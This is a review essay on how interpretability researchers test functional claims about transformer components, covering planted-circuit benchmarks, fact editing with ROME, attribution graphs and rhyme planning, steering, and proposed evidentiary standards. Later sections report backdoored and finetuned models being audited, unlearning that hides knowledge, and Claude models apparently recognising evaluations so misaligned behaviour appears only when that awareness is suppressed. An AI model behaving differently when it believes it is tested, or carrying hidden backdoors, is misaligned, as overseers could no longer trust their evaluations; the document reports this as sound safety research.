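Researchers build transformers around a known algorithm to get a test closer to language models. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a readable program directly into a transformer's weights. One program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An MLP block marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, and then an attention head averages the marks up to the current position.

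The compiler gives each variable its own part of the residual stream and leaves most weights at zero, so a compiled network looks little like a trained one. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to carry out known algorithms. They assigned each step to a component, applied interchange interventions during training, and penalised the network whenever its output differed from the algorithm's. This penalty alone would let unassigned components contribute to the output, so they also penalised any change in the output when they swapped those components' activations. The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the name circuit.

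In tests on 16 of these networks, ACDC recovered the planted circuits well, and so did a search using integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps between two inputs. The simpler gradient estimate did poorly. Previously, researchers comparing search methods often had to treat a circuit found by hand as the right answer.

### Recovery and faithfulness on one benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses both planted and learned circuits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, asked each search method for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of a model's edges upwards. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the method's distance from the model is

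$$\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where 0 is best. They also trained a network with a planted name circuit, and measured how often a method ranks a true edge above a false one. Guessing should be right about half the time.

| Search method | Recovery of planted circuit (1 is best) | Distance, GPT-2 small | Distance, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
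| Gradient estimate, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Gradient estimate, values from altered prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than guessing when used to recover the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and that it measures edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Replacing activations with average values instead of values from an altered prompt made little difference to recovery but gave much less faithful circuits in GPT-2, partly because the benchmark tests circuits with values from altered prompts.

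The recovery scores come from only one small network, and random ranking's score of 0.44 suggests that they are noisy. Still, a method's faithfulness in GPT-2 doesn't reliably predict whether it can find a known circuit. Nobody has a complete account of GPT-2's circuit, so we can't tell whether exact patching works better there or only scores higher.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. The best new entries reached distances of 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.01 in Qwen-2.5 on the name task. Combining several methods helped, and so did dropping edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts. No method was best on every measure. The results include no planted-circuit scores for the new entries, so they show gains in faithfulness but don't show whether the new entries are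 better at recovering planted circuits.

The benchmark also uses interchange accuracy to test methods for finding a variable inside an activation. SAE features did no better than the activation's ordinary coordinates. For the answer to a science question in Gemma 2, SAE features averaged 70% across layers, compared with 82% for the coordinates. In the competition, a nonlinear search scored 83% for a city's continent in Llama 3.1, compared with 75% for distributed alignment search. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible search may have learned the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

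### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether a faithfulness score can pick the better of two circuits of the same size. They replaced the signals excluded from each circuit with values from other prompts, averages or zeros, and scored the circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's (using KL divergence). On separate prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model (or the correct answer, for the greater-than task), always using replacement values from other prompts. The score misranks a pair when the circuit with the better score does worse on this second measure.

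They first made circuits by swapping some parts of a known circuit for parts outside it, so a search method could not have caused any errors in ranking. The score still misranked some pairs in each of the 14 tasks. In one planted network, with zeros as the replacement values, it ranked the altered circuit above the planted one in 71.7% of comparisons. In those comparisons, the altered circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often than the planted one did.

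Circuits from four automated search methods had the same problem. On four tasks in models that had learned their own circuits, the score misranked 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, even when the replacement values came from other prompts. These mistakes were usually small, with an average loss of about one to two percentage points. Some disagreement is expected when both tests use the same kind of replacement, because matching probabilities and matching answers are different goals. Replacing values with zeros or averages generally caused more errors, and sometimes much larger losses.

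Geng and colleagues suspected that replacing the excluded signals changes the conditions in which the remaining components work, and that some circuits tolerate this better than others. They took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the intact model's signals, without changing either circuit. This corrected the ranking for 96 pairs, and for 60, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, which made a correction easier to find, but they counted it only if it also held on new prompts.

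This is good evidence that the replacement values contribute to the errors, though Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can agree with the model's answers without being the true mechanism. Their test of behaviour also replaces the excluded signals, so it doesn't show how the circuit behaves under normal conditions.

### From planted circuits to learned ones

Recovering planted circuits shows that a method can find a mechanism with clear boundaries. InterpBench creates these boundaries by penalising any influence from outside the circuit during training. GPT-2 small was trained without such a penalty, and its name task involves backup heads, opposing heads and MLPs that the published circuit leaves unexplained. A search method could therefore do well on every network with a planted circuit without being tested on backup heads.

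Each planted network also performs a single task, and Gupta and colleagues say their networks have too few features to show superposition. The algorithms came from programs that people or GPT-4 wrote, so a readable description was certain to exist. A network trained on ordinary text may have no comparably short description.

Gupta and colleagues found that their networks resembled naturally trained ones. The weights had a similar distribution, and the effect of removing components on accuracy was closer to that in naturally trained networks than it was for compiled networks. But the naturally trained networks had learned the same small tasks, so this is little evidence that the resemblance extends to language models. In the recovery-gap study, the score misranked 18.0% of pairs of discovered circuits in models that had learned their own circuits, compared with 8.7% in networks with planted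 circuits. The tasks and models also differed, so the gap may not be due to planting, but an error rate measured on planted circuits could underestimate the rate on learned ones.

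## Editing and steering through a component

If a component has the function assigned to it, researchers should be able to predict how changing it will affect the model's behaviour. Editing changes some of the model's weights, while steering changes only its activations as it runs. The two best-known cases concern how models store facts and whether they plan rhymes. In both, the interventions often worked as predicted, but researchers disagree about how far these results support the explanations behind the interventions.

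### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They used causal tracing, a kind of activation patching that corrupts the subject of a sentence with noise. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

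1. Run the model normally. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the tower's name. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but at one token insert the MLP outputs from the normal run, and measure how far the probability recovers.

This recovery, called the tracing effect, was on average largest in early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs there store the fact. Each test usually restores five or ten neighbouring layers together, so tracing doesn't identify a single layer.

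To test this conclusion, they developed an editing method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, $W$, as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key $k_*$ is the input to this matrix at the last token of the subject. ROME uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model give a chosen false answer, then changes the matrix so that the key produces that value. For a key of unit length, the simplest such change is

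$$W' = W + (v_*-Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives $v_*$. The value for any other key changes only in proportion to that key's overlap with $k_*$. If the key for Marseille had an overlap of 0.1 with the key for Paris, an edit to Paris would shift Marseille's value a tenth as much as Paris's. ROME uses statistics from other text to limit such side effects.

ROME was clearly a better editing method than ordinary finetuning. Finetuning GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, changed the intended fact every time, but it also made the model wrong on nearly 90% of prompts about similar subjects. ROME's edits carried over to rewordings and affected fewer of those prompts. They worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues took this agreement with causal tracing as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

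*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies the editing method ROME to a language model that isn't a transformer, points out that the method starts from a general fact: any linear transformation can act as a memory for keys and values. Being able to write a new pair into a matrix therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to store facts there during training. ROME also searches for a value that produces the desired answer, so an edit might succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as some fitted directions do in swapping experiments.

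### Editing works almost everywhere

Meng and colleagues averaged the results of tracing and editing over many facts before comparing them. These averages can agree even if tracing a particular fact doesn't show where to edit it. Suppose tracing locates half the facts at layer 4 and half at layer 8, but every fact is easiest to edit at layer 6. Both averages are layer 6, but a researcher who edited each fact where tracing located it would always use the wrong layer.

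Hase and colleagues therefore compared the two fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

At layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default in this model, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing also placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside layers 4–9, which ROME and a related method normally edit.

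ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain within most layers. But tracing also added little when the choice of layer left much more variation to explain. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

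The gain was largest when editing resembled tracing as closely as possible, with noise added to the subject and the model trained to give the right answer anyway. Even then, choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing result to choose one.

Hase and colleagues hypothesize that edits work at so many layers because information about a fact builds up across layers, and a change at one layer can override what the others contribute. On this view, a fact could sit in any of a large number of layers, although only some of them actually hold it. If that is right, a successful edit at layer 6 is weak evidence that the fact was stored there, because an edit at layer 13 would probably have succeeded too.

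They still accept causal tracing as a way to show where representations carry information about a fact, but they treat where to intervene to change the model's output as a separate question. They also credit it with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better on average, though they did not test that choice of token fact by fact. Their experiments cover short English prompts and two models with at most 6 billion parameters. Within those limits, the results undermine the use of editing to confirm a fact's location more than they undermine the tracing measurement itself.

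### Whether knowledge neurons hold knowledge

A related claim is that some individual neurons store facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu et al., 2024) traces this idea to a 2021 study by Geva and colleagues, who found that MLP neurons respond to fairly shallow patterns, such as periods of time that end with the letter "a", and then change which token the model is likely to produce next. In 2022, Dai and colleagues went further and proposed that some of these neurons, which they called knowledge neurons, store facts such as "Canada's capital is Ottawa". They tested this by amplifying or suppressing the neurons they had found for a fact and checking whether the model became more or less likely to express it.

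Niu and colleagues accept that changing MLP weights can change which facts a model expresses, but they found that the same editing methods could also change how it handles grammar. A neuron that helps choose between "this" and "these", for example, doesn't store anything we would normally call a fact about the world. They conclude that MLPs store complex patterns, some of which help produce factual sentences, and that calling these patterns knowledge is at best an oversimplification.

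Part of this dispute is about what "knowledge" means, which no experiment can settle. But the claim that an edit changes what a model knows also has testable consequences. If an edit changes the model's knowledge of Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, the change should also appear when someone asks which country's government sits in Rome, or asks for the capital while describing Canada without naming it. The usual test of generalisation doesn't cover such cases. The paraphrases that Hase and colleagues used kept the exact wording of the subject, so an edit could pass just by attaching a new answer to that wording.

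Later work suggests that an edited fact looks different in the weights from a learned one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the simple form of ROME's update to identify, from the weights, the edited layer and the type of fact changed, such as a capital city. This doesn't tell us how the model stored the original fact, but it is another reason not to treat a successful edit as showing how models ordinarily store facts.

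By November 2026, the evidence favoured the view that facts are spread out but still partly readable. Shone and Dunlap tied facts to many neurons for related concepts, and they also report that models recall facts through several paths. MLPs therefore matter for recalling facts, but the idea that a fact sits in one layer, or in a few neurons of its own, has not held up.

### Attribution graphs and a rhyming rabbit

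The planning claim comes from attribution graphs, maps of how a model reaches one output on one prompt. To make them, researchers train a transcoder, a network that takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output using a small number of active features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a version with 30 million features to replace the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They copied the attention patterns from the real model and added "error nodes" for what the features failed to reproduce. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected others and the output, removed the weak connections, and manually grouped features with similar meanings. The resulting graph describes the substitute network, so it is a hypothesis about Claude. It also can't explain why attention heads attend where they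 do. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude ended the second line with "a starving rabbit". Features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

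They then intervened on the real model:

- When they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break and activated one for "green", the probability of the last word changed. Doing the same at other tokens had no effect.
- The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line into wording that suited "habit".
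- In a random sample of 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. Claude ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

This is strong evidence that features active at the line break can affect the rest of the line. The link between "rabbit" and "like" is especially useful because the graph predicted it before the intervention. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for the eventual rhyme in only about half the poems they examined. They say their transcoder may have missed the features in the other half, or Claude may not always plan.

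The sample lines also vary in how naturally they lead to the chosen word. After a first line about moonlight, activating "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the colour follows naturally from the meadow. In a poem about a bot named Claude, it produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing earlier in the line leads to "green". Activating "rabbit" in a poem about rain gave a line ending in "a timid hare", so here the feature seems to have supplied an animal rather than a particular word. None of these three endings rhymes with its first line, so the intervention could override the rhyme, which a good planner would have tried to keep.

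### Forward and backward planning

Whether these results count as planning depends on how planning is defined. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between finding that a position in the text predicts the coming rhyme and finding that it influences the rhyme. A classifier may predict the rhyme better from one position than from others, but that position is a "causally active planning site" only if replacing its activation with one from a run with a different rhyme pushes the output towards the other rhyme. The "rabbit" features meet something like this stricter standard.

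Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require more. Ameisen also worked on the Claude study. Their definition has two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that make the planned word fit.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the difference between forward and backward planning. A model might represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and that representation might cause it to write "Austin" two words later. This would be forward planning. It wouldn't be backward planning, which requires the planned word to affect the words before it, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. Being able to predict a later word from a model's activations is even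 weaker evidence of planning. A model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future outputs without planning any of them.

Hanna and Ameisen first tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on planning one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The largest model chose "an" more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article.

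Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five often corrected it, while multiplying random features did not. Neither intervention made much difference when "a" was the right answer, probably because the models default to "a".

Much of the "accountant" feature's effect on the score of "an" must pass through other features. Hanna and Ameisen tested for a direct effect by changing the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and boosting the planning features hurt as often as it helped. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single phrase. They reply that a similar mechanism chooses "is" or "are" before a number, as in "there is 1 dog left", which is less likely to be a stored phrase. A comparable test with Spanish articles was less successful.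 Together, the results are good evidence of backward planning over a distance of one word.

For rhyming couplets, which require a longer plan, the evidence was mostly against planning. Qwen-3 seems to start the second line with little information about how it will end. Near the end of that line, features that signal this position make the model attend back to the last word of the first line and bring the rhyming sound forward. This resembles the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude.

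To test whether models plan ahead, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and activated those for another sound. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, while the largest model normally rhymes about 60% of the time. The words in the middle of the second line also changed.

Changes to the words in the middle of a line aren't enough to show backward planning, because the new words might do nothing to prepare for the new rhyme. To test whether they did, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under the intervention, then asked each model to finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the altered line had prepared for that rhyme, the models should have found the rhyme more easily when finishing that line. They did about equally well with both lines.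 The two largest models did slightly better with the altered line, but the differences were too small to be good evidence of backward planning.

They did find possible signs of planning over short phrases. For instance, a feature for "night" could be active before the model wrote "in the night". Activating such features in the middle of simple stories sometimes led the larger models to write a whole fitting phrase. The effect depended heavily on the strength of the intervention, and few outputs made sense, contained the word and adapted the text to fit it.

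Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested forward planning much more widely, in models from four families with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their method was simpler. For example, they subtracted the average activation for lines that rhyme with "sick" from the average for lines that rhyme with "pain", and added the difference to the activations at the end of the first line. They used the same approach to change the answers to questions. Across the models, steering could change a rhyme or answer several tokens later. Effects on later words therefore also occur in models other than Claude, and can be found without Anthropic's transcoder.

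The results for couplets may differ because the models differ. Claude 3.5 Haiku is much more capable than the Qwen-3 models, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with size. But the tests also differ: Lindsey and colleagues showed that the line changes along with the intended word, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the changed line makes that word easier to reach. There is good evidence that Claude has features for rhyme words and that these features affect the line. The "rabbit" example supports the claim that Claude works backwards from those words, and applying Hanna and Ameisen's stricter test to many of its poems would show how often it does so.

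The label "planning feature" describes how a model sometimes uses a feature, not the feature's fixed function. The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in all kinds of text, and the features that Hanna and Ameisen found also seem simply to represent a word. Whether a model is planning depends on when such a feature becomes active and how the rest of the model uses it. The circuit that handles "an accountant" differs from the one that handles couplets, so finding planning in one task isn't evidence of a general planning ability.

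### One direction, four behaviours

Steering can succeed even when the direction a researcher adds has no single meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, such as writing in a negative tone, depending on how strongly one adds it. A researcher who tried only one of the four strengths would steer the model successfully but give the vector a misleading label. Hewitt also found two vectors that steer towards different tasks when added separately, but towards an unrelated third task when added together.

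One could object that Hewitt searched for these vectors with gradient descent, so they might not correspond to anything the model uses. Hewitt replies that averages of activations and features from sparse autoencoders are no more natural, and asks anyone who disagrees to define "natural" precisely. The result is still a limited criticism of the planning study, because Lindsey and colleagues found the "rabbit" features by looking at what was active while Claude was writing the poem, not by searching for a vector that would make it write "rabbit". But Hewitt's experiment shows that successful steering can't establish what a direction means without this kind of evidence.

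The strength of an intervention also matters because an effect well above normal activation shows that the model can respond to a signal, but is weaker evidence of what the signal does at its usual strength. To make Claude give synonyms instead of antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues applied the synonym features at six times their normal activation, and the switch generally occurred at about four times. Suppressing a feature that is already active tests its usual role more directly, although many of their suppressions also pushed features below zero.

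Steering is more informative when a label predicts a particular new answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento" instead. Like a successful interchange intervention, this supports both the label and the claim that Claude uses the state as a step towards the capital. It doesn't show that this is the only route, and Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence of a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

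A direction that is good for detecting a behaviour can be poor for controlling it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates. They steered along a direction based on questions that Anthropic had used to build a detector for such models, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the trigger. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. Failing to control a backdoor with a detector's direction isn't evidence that the detector is wrong. Similarly, successfully editing a fact at one layer isn't evidence that the fact was stored there.

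### Using neurons with incomplete labels

A label can still be useful when it describes only part of what a component does. Shone and Dunlap tested this in a companion study of neurons in open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and the words their outputs promote. The neurons therefore needed no further training.

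The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering. Neither use requires a complete account of the neuron. A neuron that is usually more active on harmful text than on harmless text can help with detection even if it also responds to something nobody has identified. But such unknown triggers will sometimes cause false alarms, and steering with a neuron whose effects aren't fully known may change more than the user intended.

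They also used neurons to audit finetuned models, which are models given further training on a narrower set of data. They compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the models had backdoors, while others had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow data or had picked up traits from seemingly unrelated data. The comparison helped an auditor find these hidden behaviours. Finetuning largely reused the neurons' existing functions, so labels from the original model remained informative.

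For an audit, a label only has to suggest what to investigate. If a changed neuron has the label "medical advice", the auditor can ask the finetuned model medical questions and see whether its answers have changed. A wrong label wastes some of the auditor's time, but if a neuron has no useful label, the auditor may miss the behaviour altogether. These models are an easier test than many real ones because their creators trained specific behaviours into them. Broader training might change more neurons in less recognisable ways.

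Unlearning methods are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and developers often judge them by whether the model starts to fail questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined models after unlearning meant to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The models' answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but most of the methods tested seemed to hide it rather than remove it, through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor.

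## Standards for judging a functional claim

A label that an auditor uses only to decide where to look needs less support than one in a published explanation or in a company's account of how safe its model is. Several groups have proposed rules for how much support is enough. They disagree about whether a claim about function must pass its own tests or can be accepted because the work built on it succeeds.

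### Stating what a result assumes

If patching a head changes the answer, this shows that the head normally supplies the answer only if the patch did not open a route the model doesn't otherwise use. Economists call conditions like this identification assumptions, because a result identifies a cause only if they hold, and normally state them at the start of a paper. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers should do the same. A larger patching effect doesn't remove the need to assume that no new route was opened, since the whole effect could come through that route.

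Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section listing its identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Lin and Liu judged that eight of the ten relied at least partly on a validation score, such as faithfulness, where they should have stated an assumption. The other two were about how such scores can mislead.

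The audit's totals are weaker evidence than they appear. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, had one person code them, and say the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions, but they saw only the title, abstract and publication details. They couldn't tell from an abstract whether a paper had such a section, so the larger audit adds almost nothing on this point. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how they settled disagreements.

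At least one of the audit's grades also seems harsh. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for completeness and reported its failures, but the audit gives them no credit for running a test that could have counted against their claim.

The rule that Lin and Liu propose has five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is about a cause or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim.
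3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

Most of the value is in the fourth part. Authors could satisfy the others by copying standard paragraphs from paper to paper, a risk that Lin and Liu acknowledge.

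Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position* (a different paper with the same main title), look at the gap between what a method measures and what researchers want to conclude. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which starts with association, moves to the effects of interventions, and ends with what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

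| Method | What the evidence supports | What researchers want to claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | These directions reconstruct activations with few active at once | These are the model's concepts, and no other set would do |
| Automated description of a feature | The description predicts when the feature is active on new text | The feature represents the concept described |
| Circuit discovery | Ablating the circuit changes behaviour on the tested prompts | The circuit is a key cause of the behaviour |

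If a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a harmful request, the layer contains information about refusal, but the model may not use that information. If changing the activations makes the model refuse, the change works under the tested conditions, but it may not work against a new jailbreak. The model may also normally refuse by some other means.

Claims at the top of the ladder are counterfactual, such as the claim that a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic for a single activation, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the activation changed. It is harder to know whether the edit changed only the intended concept. For example, if every positive text in the data is about films and every negative one is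 about politics, analyzing those texts alone cannot separate a direction for sentiment from a direction for topic.

### Criteria for the label itself

Mechanistic Validity, the project behind *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, sets criteria for the interpretation as well as the experiment. Researchers should declare, before collecting evidence, whether a claim is about the model's machinery, its algorithm or the problem it solves, and afterwards check every sentence against evidence of that kind. They should write "a circuit" rather than "the circuit" until a second discovery method with different assumptions has found it too. A claim about a mechanism in general needs evidence from a second model family. They should also report coverage:

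$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{tested cases in which the claim holds}}{\text{all tested cases}}$$

The project then grades each claim as proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated or validated.

These are reasonable demands, but the project's own grading shows how easily a checklist can be misapplied. Its example of coverage is the 76.9% for head 10.7, which isn't a share of cases. The 80% of sampled tokens that fit copy suppression would be closer, though the sample included only tokens where the head had most effect. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* gives modular addition the top grade, with the comment "Every weight matrix explained", but researchers still disagree about whether trained networks use the clock algorithm.

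*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a broader framework that also covers stability across repeated runs and usefulness to people. One of its measures is specificity, the effect on the target behaviour as a share of the effects on all tested behaviours:

$$\text{specificity}=\frac{|s(B)|}{\sum_{B'}|s(B')|}$$

Here $s(B)$ is the effect of the intervention on the target behaviour $B$, and the sum covers $B$ and the control behaviours. Suppose removing a head changes the score on the name task by 3 and the scores on two control tasks by 0.5 each. The head's specificity is $3/4=0.75$. With ten control tasks that each change by 0.5, the same head's specificity would be $3/8$, or about 0.38. A specificity value therefore means little without the list of controls.

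Another measure is how much an explanation improves people's predictions of the model's behaviour on new inputs. This comes closest to testing whether a label serves its purpose, but it requires expensive experiments with people, and according to the survey, any threshold for success would be somewhat arbitrary.

### Judging work by what it achieves

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks, and its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should judge their work by measured success on tasks that matter for safety.

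The team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was a large part of the reason. It spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features, but could not say how much a smaller error helped anyone understand a model. It learned more from practical tests. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this mostly turned out to be false. SAEs did prove useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

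The team's main example of success is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model recognised them as tests. Anthropic researchers built a steering vector for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted the vector from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They found a problem that the ordinary tests had missed, even though they only partly understood what was happening inside the model.

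The team disagrees with the other proposals less than it first appears, because it also counts testing a risky prediction as a useful task. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests, which researchers can test. The team also warns that a method can succeed on a task for the wrong reason. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss lies that come without them.

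The main objection is that success on a task can be consistent with several internal explanations. Joshi and colleagues point out that if nobody knows which explanation is right, a method that works in one setting can fail in another. Subtracting the vector may have shown how Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it thinks a situation is real, or it may have made the model less careful in general. Google DeepMind's team describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty.

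The same problem arose with a later model. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's report that suppressing representations of "evaluation awareness" modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. Anthropic suggested that Claude might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or that wondering whether a request is a test might be part of how Claude recognises misuse in any setting. Only the first explanation suggests that the tests understate the danger. The suppression also made Claude say less often that it was being tested, but apparently had little effect on awareness it did not express, so it may not have removed evaluation awareness itself.

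The measured increase is enough for an auditor who wants to know whether something could be wrong, but predicting how the model will treat its users requires choosing between the explanations.

### Checking claims after publication

A verdict on a functional claim can go out of date, whichever standards researchers use. Lan and colleagues want review to continue after publication, partly because it took a third paper to reconcile the two accounts of networks that combine permutations. They propose a public platform for replications, negative results and criticisms, many of which now get lost in chat servers and social media threads. Experienced researchers would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, as biologists did for reporting microarray experiments.

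Lan and colleagues also want a record of which experiments and earlier claims each claim depends on. For example, when Cammarata withdrew the interpretation of the car detector, such a record could have shown which later claims about superposition relied on it. They say the guidelines should help reviewers, not certify that a study is right. The proposal has not been tested, and it would depend on researchers volunteering a good deal of work.

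AI agents could do some of this work. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) present MechEvalAgent, which reads a study, reruns its code and tries to extend its findings to new data or another model. They tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research: ten replications by AI agents, ten attempts by AI agents at open-ended questions, and ten projects by people. Human experts used the same checklist.

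| Dimension | Agreement with experts | Agreement when the agent saw only the written report |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 89.3% | 84.7% |
| Reproducibility | 80.6% | 26.4% |
| Generalisability | 81.1% | 24.4% |

An agent that reads only the report can judge whether the argument is coherent, but not whether the results hold. The full agent caught 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found and reported 51 more. If these are all items on the checklist, it disagreed with the experts on 71 items. An evaluator that passed everything would have disagreed on 87, so the 77% of known failures caught is a better measure of the agent's performance than its agreement rate of above 80%. Only one expert, one of the paper's authors, assessed each study, so we don't know how often two experts would agree, or how many of the extra 51 failures other experts would accept.

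MechEvalAgent is also better suited to checking component findings than role claims. It found at least one reproducibility failure in 93% of the studies, and many of these failures were due to missing software or code that would not run. A study could pass all those checks and still be wrong about what a head does.

Another way to test an AI interpreter is to check whether it gives components the same labels as published research, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* gives good reasons not to rely on such matches. In the paper's test, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 experimented on the components of six known circuits, and its explanations often matched the published ones.

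A component's published label may be wrong. Earlier researchers called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 passages of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

The agent may also remember the answer. When the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the name circuit, it listed head 9.9 and the others by number, along with most of their roles, without running an experiment. To test whether it relied on memory, they mixed scrambled results into the experimental data. Accuracy fell sharply only when more than 70% of the data was scrambled. So Claude used the data, but below that level it could have stayed accurate either from memory or from the patterns that remained.

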